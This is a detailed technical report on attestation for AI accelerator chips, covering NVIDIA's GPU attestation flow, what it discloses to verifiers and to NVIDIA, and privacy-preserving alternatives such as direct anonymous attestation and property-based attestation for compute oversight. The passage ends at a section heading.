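# Privacy-preserving and property-based attestation for AI compute oversight

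## What an AI chip's attestation proves and reveals today

In attestation, a computing device sends a verifier signed evidence of what it is and what firmware it runs. Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its parts. Cloud customers rely on attestation to confirm that a rented machine is genuine before they put confidential data on it. Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and people who work on AI governance see attestation as a possible way to oversee them. An authority could in principle collect evidence from exported chips to check whether they still run approved firmware or are still with their licensed owners.

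An AI chip's attestation currently identifies the individual chip and its exact software. Privacy-preserving attestation refers to cryptographic schemes that would let a device prove what a checker needs to know while disclosing less. Direct anonymous attestation hides which device signed. Property-based attestation proves that a device's configuration has a required property without revealing the exact configuration. Engineers have built such schemes for other devices, but no AI chip is publicly known to offer one. AI chips do offer ordinary attestation, and NVIDIA, the leading maker, has documented its version in some detail.

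### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a public formula computes from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. A chip can therefore record exactly which firmware it loaded by recording the firmware's hash, which engineers call a measurement. A measurement hides very little, because anyone with copies of all the released firmware versions can hash each one and look for the match.

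A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the secret key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this secret key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the message since. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular device or organisation. The signer may have its own certificate, so certificates can form a chain that ends at a root certificate the checker already trusts.

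*Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), by the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes standards for this technology, describes how attestation works. A device holds a unique key pair and a certificate from its vendor. It signs claims about its own state and sends them with the certificate to a verifier, which tests the claims against a policy. The article adds that the verifier must have some privilege to grant or withhold, because attestation adds no security if the verifier only logs results that nobody reads.

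### One attestation, step by step

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips used to train and run most large AI models) support attestation as part of confidential computing, a mode in which hardware encryption keeps a customer's data from the cloud operator. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU releases the keys for a confidential session only after the attestation chain passes validation. The fullest independent account of the procedure comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis based on NVIDIA's published code and on experiments with its H100 chip.

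Each GPU is manufactured with a secret device key in its hardware, and NVIDIA issues a certificate that identifies the chip as an authentic NVIDIA GPU. When the GPU starts, code that nobody can rewrite loads and authenticates the first piece of firmware. The GPU then combines its fused secret with measurements of specific firmware to derive a second key pair, the attestation key, so altering that firmware produces a different key. The device key signs a certificate for the attestation key.

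The verifier starts a check by generating a nonce, a fresh random number, and passing it to the GPU. The GPU must include the nonce in its signed report, so nobody can replay an old report from before the firmware changed.

Next the verifier assembles a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the certificates for the attestation key and the device key, and the driver software on the host machine supplies the provisioner, model and root certificates. Since an attacker may control the driver, the verifier replaces the root certificate it receives with its own copy. It then checks every signature in the chain and queries an NVIDIA service to see whether any of the certificates are revoked.

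The verifier fetches the report itself only after that. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a block of settings. It also has a block that identifies the versions of the driver and the vBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU board. The verifier uses those versions to download the matching reference values from NVIDIA, which publishes them in signed files called reference integrity manifests. It then compares the measurements with the values that the manifests allow, and the check fails if any measurement doesn't match.

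A customer can run these checks locally or hand them to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service. According to Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues at Intel and NVIDIA, the service accepts the report, fetches the reference values, checks the signatures and certificates, and returns a signed token with the results.

NVIDIA describes attestation as "independent confirmation that systems are authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". That independence is limited, because NVIDIA certifies the chip, publishes the reference values, answers the revocation queries and, when the customer uses its service, compares the chip's measurements with the reference values. Intel's Trust Authority service can verify NVIDIA GPUs locally, but Intel (2026) states that its local verifier still depends on NVIDIA for reference values and certificate status.

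A pass shows that, at some moment after the verifier chose the nonce, a chip whose key NVIDIA certified and has not revoked was running firmware and settings that match NVIDIA's manifests. This assumes that nobody has extracted the key from the chip. A pass does not show that the driver on the host is unmodified. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum titled *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that verification still passed after they loaded a modified driver module on the host. According to the reply, the GPU's measurements cover the vBIOS, the fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, but a separate attestation of the main processor has to cover the host driver. NVIDIA's mechanism also does not establish where the machine physically is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points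 out.

### What each step discloses

The disclosures differ from step to step, and so do their recipients.

| Step | What it discloses | Who learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Request with a nonce | Earliest possible time of the report | The verifier |
| Certificate chain | Which individual GPU this is | The verifier |
| Revocation query | That someone is now checking this GPU | NVIDIA |
| Signed report | Exact firmware, settings and driver version | The verifier |
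| Download of reference values | Driver and vBIOS versions in use | NVIDIA |
| Result token | Unique device number, chip model, exact versions, debug and secure-boot state, pass or fail | Whoever receives the token |

When NVIDIA's own service is the verifier, the company also sees the IP address the request came from. NVIDIA's privacy notice says it collects IP addresses, the device's unique identity and the certificates that identify it, to run the service and for security, debugging and troubleshooting. NVIDIA promises to delete the data once they are no longer needed for those purposes, but the notice doesn't specify a period.

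A customer whose policy needs only a pass-or-fail result still receives detailed information about every GPU, as a sample token in Intel's documentation shows. The token covers two GPUs from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which followed Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. For each GPU, it lists a different 48-digit device number, the driver version (590.48.01), the vBIOS version (97.00.D9.00.35) and the result of each check. A single true-or-false value then summarizes the results for all the GPUs in the request, which can cover up to eight. Intel recommends using this value as the main field for a pass-or-fail policy. The current version of NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the official list of the token's fields, has 31 entries for each chip.

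Deleting the device number from the token would reveal less about the chip, but the verifier could still identify it, because the signature on the report verifies only against that chip's own public key. The verifier also learns the chip's configuration, because it needs the versions to choose the right reference values and exact measurements to compare against them. Hiding the chip's identity or configuration would take a different kind of signature or check.

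Because a chip's identity stays the same across reports, someone who receives one every day can link them to learn when the operator updated the firmware, how long it left a known flaw unpatched, when the machine's network address changed, and when the chip stopped sending reports.

### Fleet Intelligence as a running case

Such repeated checks already take place. NVIDIA (2026) announced in May that Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data-centre GPUs, was generally available. The owner of the machines installs an agent, a small program that runs on each host and sends data to a service NVIDIA operates. According to NVIDIA's (2026) notes on its open-source code, the agent uses under 100 megabytes of memory and under 1 per cent of processor time, and its operations are read-only. The agent can also write its data to local files, so an operator can inspect what it gathers. Joining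 is free and, at first, voluntary, though Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that NVIDIA will require the tool of cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs.

The integrity check in Fleet Intelligence is the attestation described above, run daily or on demand. According to NVIDIA, the agent obtains measurements from the GPU, signed under the device's certificates, and forwards them to the Remote Attestation Service. That service compares them with the reference values and returns a pass or fail to Fleet Intelligence. The operator sees the result on a dashboard and can download a fleet report that includes integrity status. Under this arrangement, a regulator would get the result second-hand, from the operator or from NVIDIA.

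Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, but offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Intel's documentation lists the Hopper H100 among the chips that can attest, so the limitation is in the service. For a Hopper GPU, the serial number and firmware version on the Fleet Intelligence dashboard come from software on the host, without a signed integrity check.

NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the much larger set of data collected alongside the check. The agent records each GPU's serial number and another unique identifier, the driver and vBIOS versions, and the host's name, public and private IP addresses, network interface hardware address, disk serial numbers and last boot time. Operators sort their machines into location groups themselves. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, the service keeps data for 365 days by default.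 Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the tool also gathers the locations of individual GPUs, but that NVIDIA does not automatically receive location data from every customer.

### Telemetry is a separate disclosure

The agent also produces telemetry, a recurring stream of readings on how each GPU is working. These include utilisation, memory in use, power draw, temperature, errors, and traffic over NVLink, the high-speed connection between GPUs. NVIDIA describes on-device signing only for the integrity measurements, so the telemetry is only as reliable as the host software that reports it. Telemetry is also a greater privacy risk than integrity evidence, which describes the chip and its firmware, because readings of what the chip is doing indirectly reveal what the customer is doing.

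NVIDIA collects readings of activity in the GPU's tensor cores, the circuits that perform the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, because they are useful for analysing deep-learning programs. It collects readings of integer tensor operations to help engineers tune quantised inference, which means running a finished model at reduced numerical precision. It also records cumulative energy use to identify which workloads or tenants consume the most power. Engineers use these readings to find faults, but someone else could use them to infer when a customer started a large job, roughly how many GPUs it occupied, and whether it looked like training or inference.

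*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of proposed oversight mechanisms, cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures. They used power consumption, network bandwidth, accelerator utilisation and memory bandwidth, which are similar to the readings that Fleet Intelligence collects. The result comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against operators who disguise their workloads. Accuracy also falls when a training job is spread over several cloud providers. These limits are a serious problem for a regulator, but they do little to protect the privacy of ordinary customers, who have no reason to disguise their workloads.

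An operator can also observe its customers without a telemetry service. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* examined what is still visible from the host machine when an H100 runs in confidential mode. The contents of commands between the processor and GPU were encrypted, but most of the surrounding metadata was readable in shared memory, and large memory transfers had measurably different timing from small ones. The customer's data stayed protected on that channel, but the pattern of activity partly leaked. So even when an attestation discloses nothing about activity to a distant regulator, the operator of the host machine can still learn a good deal about it.

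### Four things to hide, and from whom

A chip's owner might want to hide its identity, configuration or location, or the activity of its customers. Ordinary attestation discloses identity and configuration directly. It discloses location only through the network address, which is a rough and sometimes misleading guide to the site. It discloses activity only if telemetry is sent with it. Disclosing one of these can also reveal another. For example, a firmware version that only one operator uses can reveal identity, and a known identity can reveal location to anyone who has the shipping records.

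Operators have commercial reasons to conceal the size, locations and utilisation of their fleets, including from NVIDIA, which supplies them with chips but also runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud. Operators' customers want their models and workloads kept confidential, but they may want the chip's identity disclosed. The Trusted Computing Group notes that checking a serial number can reassure a customer that its workload runs on the particular machine it was promised.

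The exporting state, in practice mostly the United States, wants to detect diversion, the movement of a lawfully exported chip to a place or user that its licence does not allow. Ansari observes that export controls presuppose an ability to verify who uses a chip after the sale but do not provide it. An identity, location and date for each chip would provide much of that ability. The state that hosts the data centre has reasons to resist, because the same records would give a foreign government a continuous inventory of the computing capacity on its territory. Ansari counts sovereignty concerns among the principal threats to governing AI through its hardware. A host state may still want proof of the same facts for its own regulator.

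### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Two more cryptographic tools make it conceivable to satisfy some of these interests at once. A commitment is a value that fixes a hidden number so that its author cannot later change it. The simplest kind is a hash of the number together with a long random string:

C = H(m, r)

Here m is the hidden number, r is the random string and H is the hash function. Publishing C binds the author to m. Including r prevents the guessing attack that works against plain firmware measurements, because an outsider who hashes every likely m still does not know r. To open the commitment, the author reveals m and r, and anyone can then recompute C.

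A zero-knowledge proof goes further by convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard example, a prover wants to convince a colour-blind checker that two otherwise identical balls, one red and one green, differ in colour. The checker holds one in each hand, puts both hands behind his back, swaps the balls or leaves them, and shows them again. The prover then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore convince the checker that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red. He learns nothing else from the answers because he already knew each time whether he had swapped the balls.

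For a chip, the hidden number could be a firmware measurement, and the statement could be that this measurement is on a regulator's approved list. The regulator would see the commitment and the proof, and would learn that the firmware is approved but not which version it is. The proof alone does not show that the committed measurement describes the firmware running on the chip. Showing that still requires a signature from genuine hardware, and with today's device keys that signature identifies the chip.

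## Proving a chip genuine without naming it

A manufacturer could hide its chips' identities by putting the same signing key in every one of them. A verifier would then learn that a genuine chip had signed, but not which one. However, if someone extracted the key from one chip and published it, software could imitate a genuine chip, and the manufacturer couldn't cancel the key without disabling every chip it had sold. Camenisch (2007) rejects the idea for this reason in *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained*.

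Direct anonymous attestation (DAA) gives each device its own secret, but a device's signatures don't reveal which device made them. Cryptographers designed it for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that can attest to the state of the computer containing it.

### The authority that DAA replaced

Each TPM has a permanent device key that its manufacturer has certified. If the TPM signed attestations with that key, verifiers could link all of its owner's transactions. To prevent this, the Trusted Computing Group first placed an intermediary, the privacy certification authority, between the device and the verifier. The TPM generates a new key pair, uses its device key to prove to the authority that it is genuine, and receives a certificate for the new key. The verifier sees only this certificate. The authority can remove a compromised device from its list or refuse one that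 requests suspiciously many certificates.

Camenisch describes two drawbacks of using a privacy authority. The authority takes part in every transaction, so it must always be online, yet be as secure as a certificate authority that normally works offline. It also knows which device received which certificate, so if it colludes with the verifier, or its records leak, the verifier can identify every device. NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service already has a similar role, since it receives each GPU's identity and returns a token. If NVIDIA left the device number out of the token, the service would act as a privacy authority for GPUs and have the same drawbacks.

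*Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Brickell, Camenisch and Chen, 2004) removed the need for the authority to take part in each transaction. An issuer certifies the device once. The device can then prove to any verifier that it holds a certificate without revealing which one, even to the issuer. The Trusted Computing Group adopted the scheme in version 1.2 of the TPM standard.

### Joining

The device first obtains a certificate on a secret number, f, that the issuer never sees. The issuer publishes a large number n, which is the product of two primes that only the issuer knows, and three further numbers R, S and Z. The TPM chooses f and a random number v′ and sends the issuer a commitment to f:

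U = R^f · S^v′ mod n

It also gives a zero-knowledge proof that it knows the f and v′ inside U. The issuer still needs to know that U came from a genuine TPM, so it encrypts a random number under the TPM's device key. The TPM decrypts the number and returns a hash of it together with U. The issuer then chooses a prime e and another random number v″, and computes:

A = (Z / (U · S^v″))^(1/e) mod n

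This is an e-th root modulo n, which someone who knows the prime factors of n can compute easily and nobody else has a practical way to compute. Writing v for v′ + v″, the result satisfies:

A^e · R^f · S^v = Z mod n

The numbers A, e and v together are a certificate on f. The issuer knows A and e but learns neither f nor v. (The actual scheme splits f into two halves so that the issuer can use smaller primes, but the principle is the same.)

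The issuer does learn which TPM is joining, and it uses this to limit how many certificates each TPM receives.

### Signing

If the device showed A to every verifier, A would identify it as surely as a serial number would. So before each signature, the computer that contains the TPM picks a random number w and replaces A with A′ = A · S^(−w). A′ satisfies the same equation with v + ew in place of v. Because w is random, A′ reveals practically nothing about A, and even an issuer that kept a copy of A cannot match the two. The signature contains A′ and a zero-knowledge proof that the signer knows values of e, f and v + ew that satisfy the equation.

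That proof extends a simpler one, due to Schnorr, in which a prover shows that it knows the secret exponent f in a public value y = g^f:

1. The prover picks a random r and sends t = g^r.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge c.
3. The prover returns s = r + c·f.
4. The verifier checks that g^s = t · y^c.

The check works because g^(r + c·f) equals g^r · (g^f)^c. The answer s reveals nothing about f, because the random r masks it. To turn the exchange into a signature, the prover itself computes c as a hash of t and the message. It must never reuse r for a different challenge, because anyone could then compute f = (s₁ − s₂)/(c₁ − c₂) from the two answers.

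### The pseudonym

A DAA signature also contains a pseudonym, K:

K = H(basename)^f

The basename is a text string, such as a regulator's name and a calendar quarter. H is a hash function that maps this string to an element of a mathematical group, a set of values that can be multiplied together. In a suitable group, raising a value to the power f is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover f from the result. The exponent f is the secret that the issuer certified, and the zero-knowledge proof shows that K and the certificate contain the same f.

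A toy version uses multiplication modulo 23. Suppose the first quarter's basename hashes to 2 and the second quarter's hashes to 3. A chip with f = 5 then has the first-quarter pseudonym 2^5 = 32, which is 9 modulo 23, and the second-quarter pseudonym 3^5 = 243, which is 13. A chip with f = 4 has the pseudonyms 16 and 12 in the same two quarters. The regulator sees 9 each time the first chip reports during the first quarter, so it can recognise repeat reports and, with further safeguards, count chips. It cannot tell which of the second quarter's pseudonyms belongs to the same chip. With numbers this small, anyone could find f by trial, but in Camenisch's example parameters f is 208 bits long.

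A device can also sign with a random value instead of the hashed basename, so that none of its signatures can be linked. If a verifier always uses the same basename, each device has a permanent pseudonym with that verifier, and two verifiers that share a basename can combine their records. Privacy therefore depends as much on how long a basename stays in use as on the cryptography.

The verifier recomputes H(basename), checks the proof and confirms that the signature covers the nonce it sent. It also compares K with the pseudonyms computed from any device secrets that have been extracted and published. It can do all this without contacting the issuer.

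### What the scheme guarantees

Brickell, Chen and Li (2008) introduced formal definitions of user-controlled anonymity and traceability in *Simplified Security Notions of Direct Anonymous Attestation and a Concrete Scheme*. Later authors have divided and named these guarantees somewhat differently.

*User-controlled anonymity* means that someone who sees two signatures under different basenames cannot tell whether they came from one honest device or two. *One TPM to Bind Them All*, by Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, requires this to hold even against a corrupt issuer. The user exercises control by agreeing with the verifier on whether signatures should be linkable. If a regulator imposed the basename as a licence condition, the chip's owner would have little control.

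*Traceability* means that every valid signature comes from a certified secret, and that signatures made with the same secret under the same basename always link. It does not let anyone trace a signature to a named device. Camenisch and colleagues include much of this guarantee in what they call unforgeability, which requires that an attacker who controls n certified devices can make at most n mutually unlinkable signatures under one basename.

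*Non-frameability* means that nobody can produce a signature that links to an honest device's signatures under a basename unless that device made it.

These guarantees depend on the issuer to different degrees. *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes* (Smyth, Ryan and Chen, 2015) explains that a dishonest issuer could supply a new certificate for every signature, so that no two signatures ever linked. A regulator would therefore have to trust the issuer not to make one chip look like many. Smyth and colleagues also assume an honest issuer for non-frameability, whereas Camenisch and colleagues require non-frameability to hold even if the issuer is corrupt. The stronger requirement would be valuable in export oversight, because without it an operator accused of a violation could claim that the manufacturer had forged the evidence.

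### Ordinary, ring and group signatures

DAA is one of several ways to sign, and they differ in what they hide.

| Scheme | What the verifier learns | Who can name the signer | Which signatures link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signature | The signer's public key | Anyone with that key's certificate | All of them |
| Ring signature | That the signer holds one of a listed set of keys | Nobody | None, in the basic form |
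| Group signature with opening | That the signer belongs to the group | The holder of the opening key | None, except for that holder |
| DAA | That the signer holds a certified secret | Nobody, while f stays secret | Those under the same basename |

In a ring signature, the signer collects other parties' public keys and proves that it holds the secret key to one of the keys on its list. The signer needs no issuer to certify the group and no permission to include anyone's key. For AI chips, somebody would have to circulate the fleet's public keys, and that list would itself be a kind of inventory. The basic form also has no defence against overuse, so one extracted key could sign a thousand reports that appeared to come from a thousand chips.

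Many group signatures have an opening key, whose holder can identify the signer. Brickell, Camenisch and Chen describe DAA as a group signature without this feature. DAA therefore has no opening key that an official could misuse or a thief could steal, but an enforcer who received a suspicious DAA signature would have no cryptographic way to find out which chip had made it.

### The division of work between chip and host

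A TPM has little memory and computing power, so DAA gives as much of the work as possible to the host, which is the rest of the computer. The TPM keeps f and v, computes K, and produces the parts of the proof that depend on its secrets. The host stores A and e, randomises A, and assembles the finished signature.

The host cannot sign without the TPM because it never learns the TPM's secret, f. But all of the TPM's messages pass through the host, so it can destroy anonymity at any time by attaching an identifier to them. The designers therefore lost nothing by trusting the host with the steps that protect only privacy. Removing any corrupt software from the host restores anonymity.

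The same division, in which the chip holds the secret and the host runs the privacy steps, would suit AI chips fairly well. The operator controls the host and wants to keep the chip's identity from the regulator, so it has an incentive to run those steps properly. The regulator worries about forged evidence, which the secret inside the chip prevents. The division is less suitable for a cloud customer who wants to hide from the operator, because the operator runs the privacy steps.

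### From RSA to pairings

The 2004 scheme uses the same kind of arithmetic as RSA, an older and widely used method for encryption and signatures, so it needs very long numbers. In Camenisch's example parameters, n has 2,048 bits and v has 2,536. The numbers in one signature take up about 1.2 kilobytes, and the TPM must calculate with the longest of them.

Elliptic curves provide groups in which much shorter numbers give comparable security. Some of these curves also have a pairing, a function that combines an element of one group with an element of another and satisfies:

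pair(g^x, h^y) = pair(g, h)^(xy)

With a pairing, anyone can check that hidden exponents multiply correctly. In one family of schemes, the issuer has a secret x and publishes X = h^x. To certify a value B, which contains the device's f, the issuer picks a random number k and computes D = B^(1/(x + k)). Anyone who has D, k and B can check the certificate by testing whether pair(D, X · h^k) equals pair(B, h), because the exponent x + k cancels. When signing, the device hides these values and proves in zero knowledge that they exist.

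The 2008 pairing-based scheme by Brickell, Chen and Li had much shorter keys and signatures than the RSA version, with similar security and computation. In *A Pairing-Based DAA Scheme Further Reducing TPM Resources*, Brickell and Li (2010) reduced both the TPM's work and the code it had to hold. Their scheme was about five times more efficient on the TPM than a then-recent one by Chen. TPM 2.0 also moved to elliptic curves. Its chip does little more than a Schnorr proof about its secret, and the host builds the full DAA signature around that proof. The host and verifier compute any pairings.

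### Flaws and repairs

The early schemes came with security proofs, but researchers later found flaws in both. Smyth and colleagues analysed the RSA version with an automated tool and found that someone who only observed the messages could violate its privacy. They identified a fix and showed that the revised protocol was private in a model that treats the underlying cryptography as perfect.

Joining carries a privacy risk because the issuer knows which device is joining. If the device used the same base to make a pseudonym for the issuer and later one for a verifier, the two pseudonyms would be equal, and an issuer that saw both could identify the signer. Camenisch and colleagues prevent this by putting a 0 before the text hashed to produce the base for joining, and a 1 before it for signing.

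The first version of the TPM 2.0 commands had other problems. A host could submit any group element g and obtain g^f from the TPM. An attacker who collected many such answers could find f much faster, which might leave only about 85 bits of security on a curve meant to provide 128. Someone who took control of a machine could also learn whether its TPM had made an old signature, by submitting the base from that signature and checking whether the answer matched the accompanying pseudonym. The published proof that a host could not forge attestations without its TPM was also wrong, and Camenisch and colleagues thought it could not be repaired without changing the commands.

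An earlier fix had the TPM add a random number to each signature. This made forgery provably hard, but a dishonest TPM could encode its serial number, or even f, in that number. Camenisch and colleagues instead have the TPM commit to its number before the host reveals its own. The signature uses a combination of the two, which is random as long as the host's number is. They also make the TPM derive its bases by hashing text, so a host can no longer choose an arbitrary g. When they published, the Trusted Computing Group had adopted some of these changes and was reviewing the rest.

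### What a GPU would need

DAA for AI chips is a proposal, but we can work out what it would require of a GPU from what a TPM does. The FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure, is somewhat closer to a GPU than the TPM is. *Securing Soft IP Cores in FPGA based Reconfigurable Mobile Heterogeneous Systems* (2019) describes DAA for systems built on FPGAs and notes that cryptographers no longer consider the TPM 1.2 version of DAA secure.

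The GPU's root of trust, the small protected part that starts the chip and holds its keys, would need a secret f that other parts of the chip cannot read. It would need a good source of random numbers, because reusing r would expose f. It would also need code for arithmetic on a suitable elliptic curve and for hashing text onto that curve. If the chip's cryptographic hardware supported only other curves, this arithmetic would have to run in firmware, which is slower. The host can store the certificate, so the chip would not have to.

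NVIDIA's GPUs already have a certified device key, which could authenticate the chip when it joins. The 2004 scheme's security proof holds only if the issuer handles a small batch of joins at once, about 20 to 30 in Camenisch's example. A manufacturer certifying hundreds of thousands of chips would prefer one of the variants that permit parallel joins.

The DAA signature would have to replace the identifying part of today's certificate chain. If DAA only certified the GPU's existing attestation key, which stays the same between certain firmware updates, a verifier could recognise the chip by that key. The GPU would have to sign each report directly with DAA, or generate a fresh attestation key for each report or basename. Before signing, it would also have to check that the measurements in the report were its own, or the host could get a valid anonymous signature on a false report.

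Hiding the signer would achieve little if the report still contained a serial number or a rare combination of firmware and settings. But the certificate can include attributes such as the chip's model or an expiry date, and the chip can disclose some and hide others. A GPU could therefore prove that it is an H100 without revealing which one.

A data-centre operator physically possesses its GPUs and might profit from forging evidence. Smyth and colleagues cite a hardware attack that extracted keys from a TPM's shielded memory. Extracting the secret key f from one GPU would let software sign as that GPU, and the anonymity would make it harder to identify the opened chip.

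### Whether deployed chips could be retrofitted

A firmware update might add DAA to GPUs already in use. The update would need a protected place to run and a secret from which to derive f. That secret could be the one behind the existing attestation key, but certain firmware updates change it. The chip would then have to join again with a new f, and the issuer would have to cancel the old certificate so that the chip could not appear as two. NVIDIA's public documentation does not show whether updated firmware could do this without exposing the secret to other code.

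Servers that contain a TPM might offer another route, but a TPM's signature shows only that the TPM is genuine. The TPM could sign a statement that software on the host had checked eight GPUs. The verifier would then have to trust that software, and someone might relay the evidence from GPUs in another building. A service that checked existing GPU reports and issued tokens without identifiers would be much easier to deploy, but it would bring back the privacy authority and the risk of collusion that DAA removes.

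### If the manufacturer keeps the secrets

DAA protects a device's identity from the issuer only if the issuer doesn't know the device's secret, f. Suppose a manufacturer generates f for each chip at the factory, loads it into the chip and keeps a list of these secrets. When it sees a signature with pseudonym K, it can compute H(basename)^f for each secret on the list until a result matches K. This takes one exponentiation per chip, so an ordinary server could search a million chips in minutes. Random bases would not help, because the signature contains the base. The manufacturer could also sign as the chip. A government that obtained the list, by agreement, legal order or theft, could do both.

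A promise to generate f inside the chip would be hard for the owner to check. The random-number generator could be predictable to its designer, or the firmware could leak the secret gradually. Camenisch and colleagues reduce the need for trust by letting the host contribute part of the secret:

f = f_chip + f_host

The issuer certifies the sum without learning it. The host cannot sign alone because it lacks f_chip, and a manufacturer that kept f_chip could not recognise the pseudonym without f_host. This split, together with the jointly chosen random number, protects anonymity even if the TPM is malicious, provided the host is honest. For a state that hosts the chips but distrusts their foreign manufacturer, this would be substantially better than a promise to delete keys. The regulator would need the issuer to limit each chip to one valid certificate. Otherwise, an operator could join repeatedly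 with different values of f_host and make one chip look like several.

### Post-quantum versions in 2025 and 2026

A large enough quantum computer could break both the RSA and the elliptic-curve versions. An attacker who had one could recover the issuer's secret and certify chips that don't exist. The attacker could also compute f from a pseudonym that a chip used when it joined under its real identity, and then recognise that chip's old signatures under any basename. Attestations that a regulator kept for many years might therefore lose their anonymity.

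Most of the candidate replacements rely on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Some lattice problems are thought to be hard even for quantum computers. *A Framework for Efficient Lattice-Based DAA* (Chen, El Kassem and colleagues, 2019) presented a scheme with signatures of about 2 megabytes, well over a thousand times as long as those of the 2004 scheme. That is a lot of data for a TPM to handle. A data-centre host could easily send 2 megabytes a day, so for GPUs the tighter limit may be the memory and speed of the root of trust.

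Researchers have since moved towards implementation. Lesaignoux and Carmona (2024) implemented a lattice DAA scheme for communication between vehicles. *Lattice EPID with Efficient Revocation* (2026), a paper for the Eurocrypt conference, addresses the overhead of proving that a signer is not on a revocation list in a post-quantum version of EPID, Intel's variant of DAA.

According to wolfSSL's *ML-DSA and ML-KEM Support for TPM 2.0 Library Specification v1.85*, the new TPM specification adds two post-quantum algorithms: ML-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for establishing shared keys. ML-DSA is an ordinary signature scheme, so a chip that signed with its own ML-DSA key would still be identifiable.

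Work on fitting DAA into general attestation standards has been slow. *Direct Anonymous Attestation for the Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture* (Birkholz, Newton and colleagues, 2026) adds a DAA issuer to the attestation architecture of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft, last revised in March 2026, expired in September while still in the working group's last call for comments. It defines roles and protocol steps for DAA in general, so a GPU maker would still have to choose the cryptography. A maker that hardwired today's elliptic-curve arithmetic might have to replace the chips to switch to a lattice scheme.

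## Certifying a property instead of an exact configuration

Property-based attestation hides a chip's exact firmware and settings, whereas direct anonymous attestation hides which chip signed a report. *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (Sadeghi and Stüble, 2004) describes a property as an aspect of a platform's behaviour with respect to some requirement, such as keeping programs strictly separate. Two machines running different software can have the same property, and the verifier doesn't need to know what either one runs.

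### The case against exact measurements

Sadeghi and Stüble wrote about personal computers with TPMs, as did Poritz, Schunter and colleagues in *Property Attestation* (2004). Both groups objected that exact measurements disclose too much. An attacker who knows exactly what a machine runs can exploit a known flaw without first analysing the machine. Poritz and colleagues add that a list of software can undermine DAA's anonymity.

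A verifier cannot evaluate every operating system at every patch level, so in practice it approves a few mainstream configurations and rejects the rest, however secure they are. Sadeghi and Stüble also feared that large vendors and content providers would deliberately use this to exclude competitors such as Linux.

Updates cause a third problem. A verifier that lacks the new reference value rejects a patched machine. A TPM can also encrypt data so that only one exact configuration can decrypt it, and a patch would then lock the owner out of that data.

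Some of these arguments apply to AI chips more than others. Poritz and colleagues concede that exact measurement can work well when machines have a few stable configurations, as in a company network. A fleet of GPUs is closer to a company network than to the world's personal computers in this respect, and NVIDIA already publishes the reference values for its own firmware. Disclosure is the more serious problem, because a verifier that sees an old firmware version learns which known flaws are unpatched. Discrimination would matter to rival chip makers if a regulator's list contained only NVIDIA's hashes.

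### A proxy that translates

Poritz and colleagues put a verification proxy between the machine and the verifier. The verifier sends the proxy a nonce and a list of the organisations whose certificates it accepts. The proxy gets an ordinary signed report from the machine over a confidential channel, works out the configuration, and looks up which properties those organisations have certified for it. It then sends the verifier a signed list of these properties.

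The machine's owner must trust the proxy to keep the configuration secret, and the verifier must trust it to translate correctly. NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service would be this kind of proxy if its tokens contained only properties. Alternatively, the proxy could run in an isolated compartment on the machine. The verifier would check the proxy's exact measurement, and the rest of the configuration would never leave the machine.

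A proxy can still reveal more than it should. For example, if the verifier accepts certificates from only one software vendor, a pass reveals that the machine runs only that vendor's software.

### A hidden configuration with a certificate

Chen, Landfermann and colleagues (2006), in *A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation*, removed the proxy. An agency evaluates configurations in advance, publishes a certificate for each one that has the property, and then stays offline. The certificates use the same kind of signature as the 2004 DAA scheme. If m is the measurement of a configuration and p is a number that represents the property, the agency picks a prime e and a random v, and computes an A that satisfies:

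A^e · R₀^m · R₁^p · S^v = Z mod n

The TPM hides its measurement in a commitment. Hashing m with a random string would hide it too, but a different formula makes it easier to prove things about the hidden number:

C = g^m · h^r mod P

Here P is a large prime, g and h are public numbers, and r is random. C reveals nothing about m, because every possible m has some r that would give the same C. The host could open C to a different m only if it knew which power of g equals h, so the parties must choose g and h in a way that keeps that power secret from the host.

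An attestation then has five steps:

1. The verifier sends a nonce.
2. The TPM picks r, computes C from the measurement in its own registers, and signs C together with the nonce. It gives C, r and the signature to the host.
3. The host finds the published certificate for m and randomises A, as in DAA.
4. The host proves in zero knowledge that it knows a certificate for property p, and that the m in this certificate is also the m inside C.
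5. The verifier checks the TPM's signature and the host's proof.

The TPM's signature guarantees that C contains the machine's real measurement. The host's proof guarantees that the agency certified that measurement, so the host cannot substitute the certificate of a better configuration.

### A hidden configuration on an agreed list

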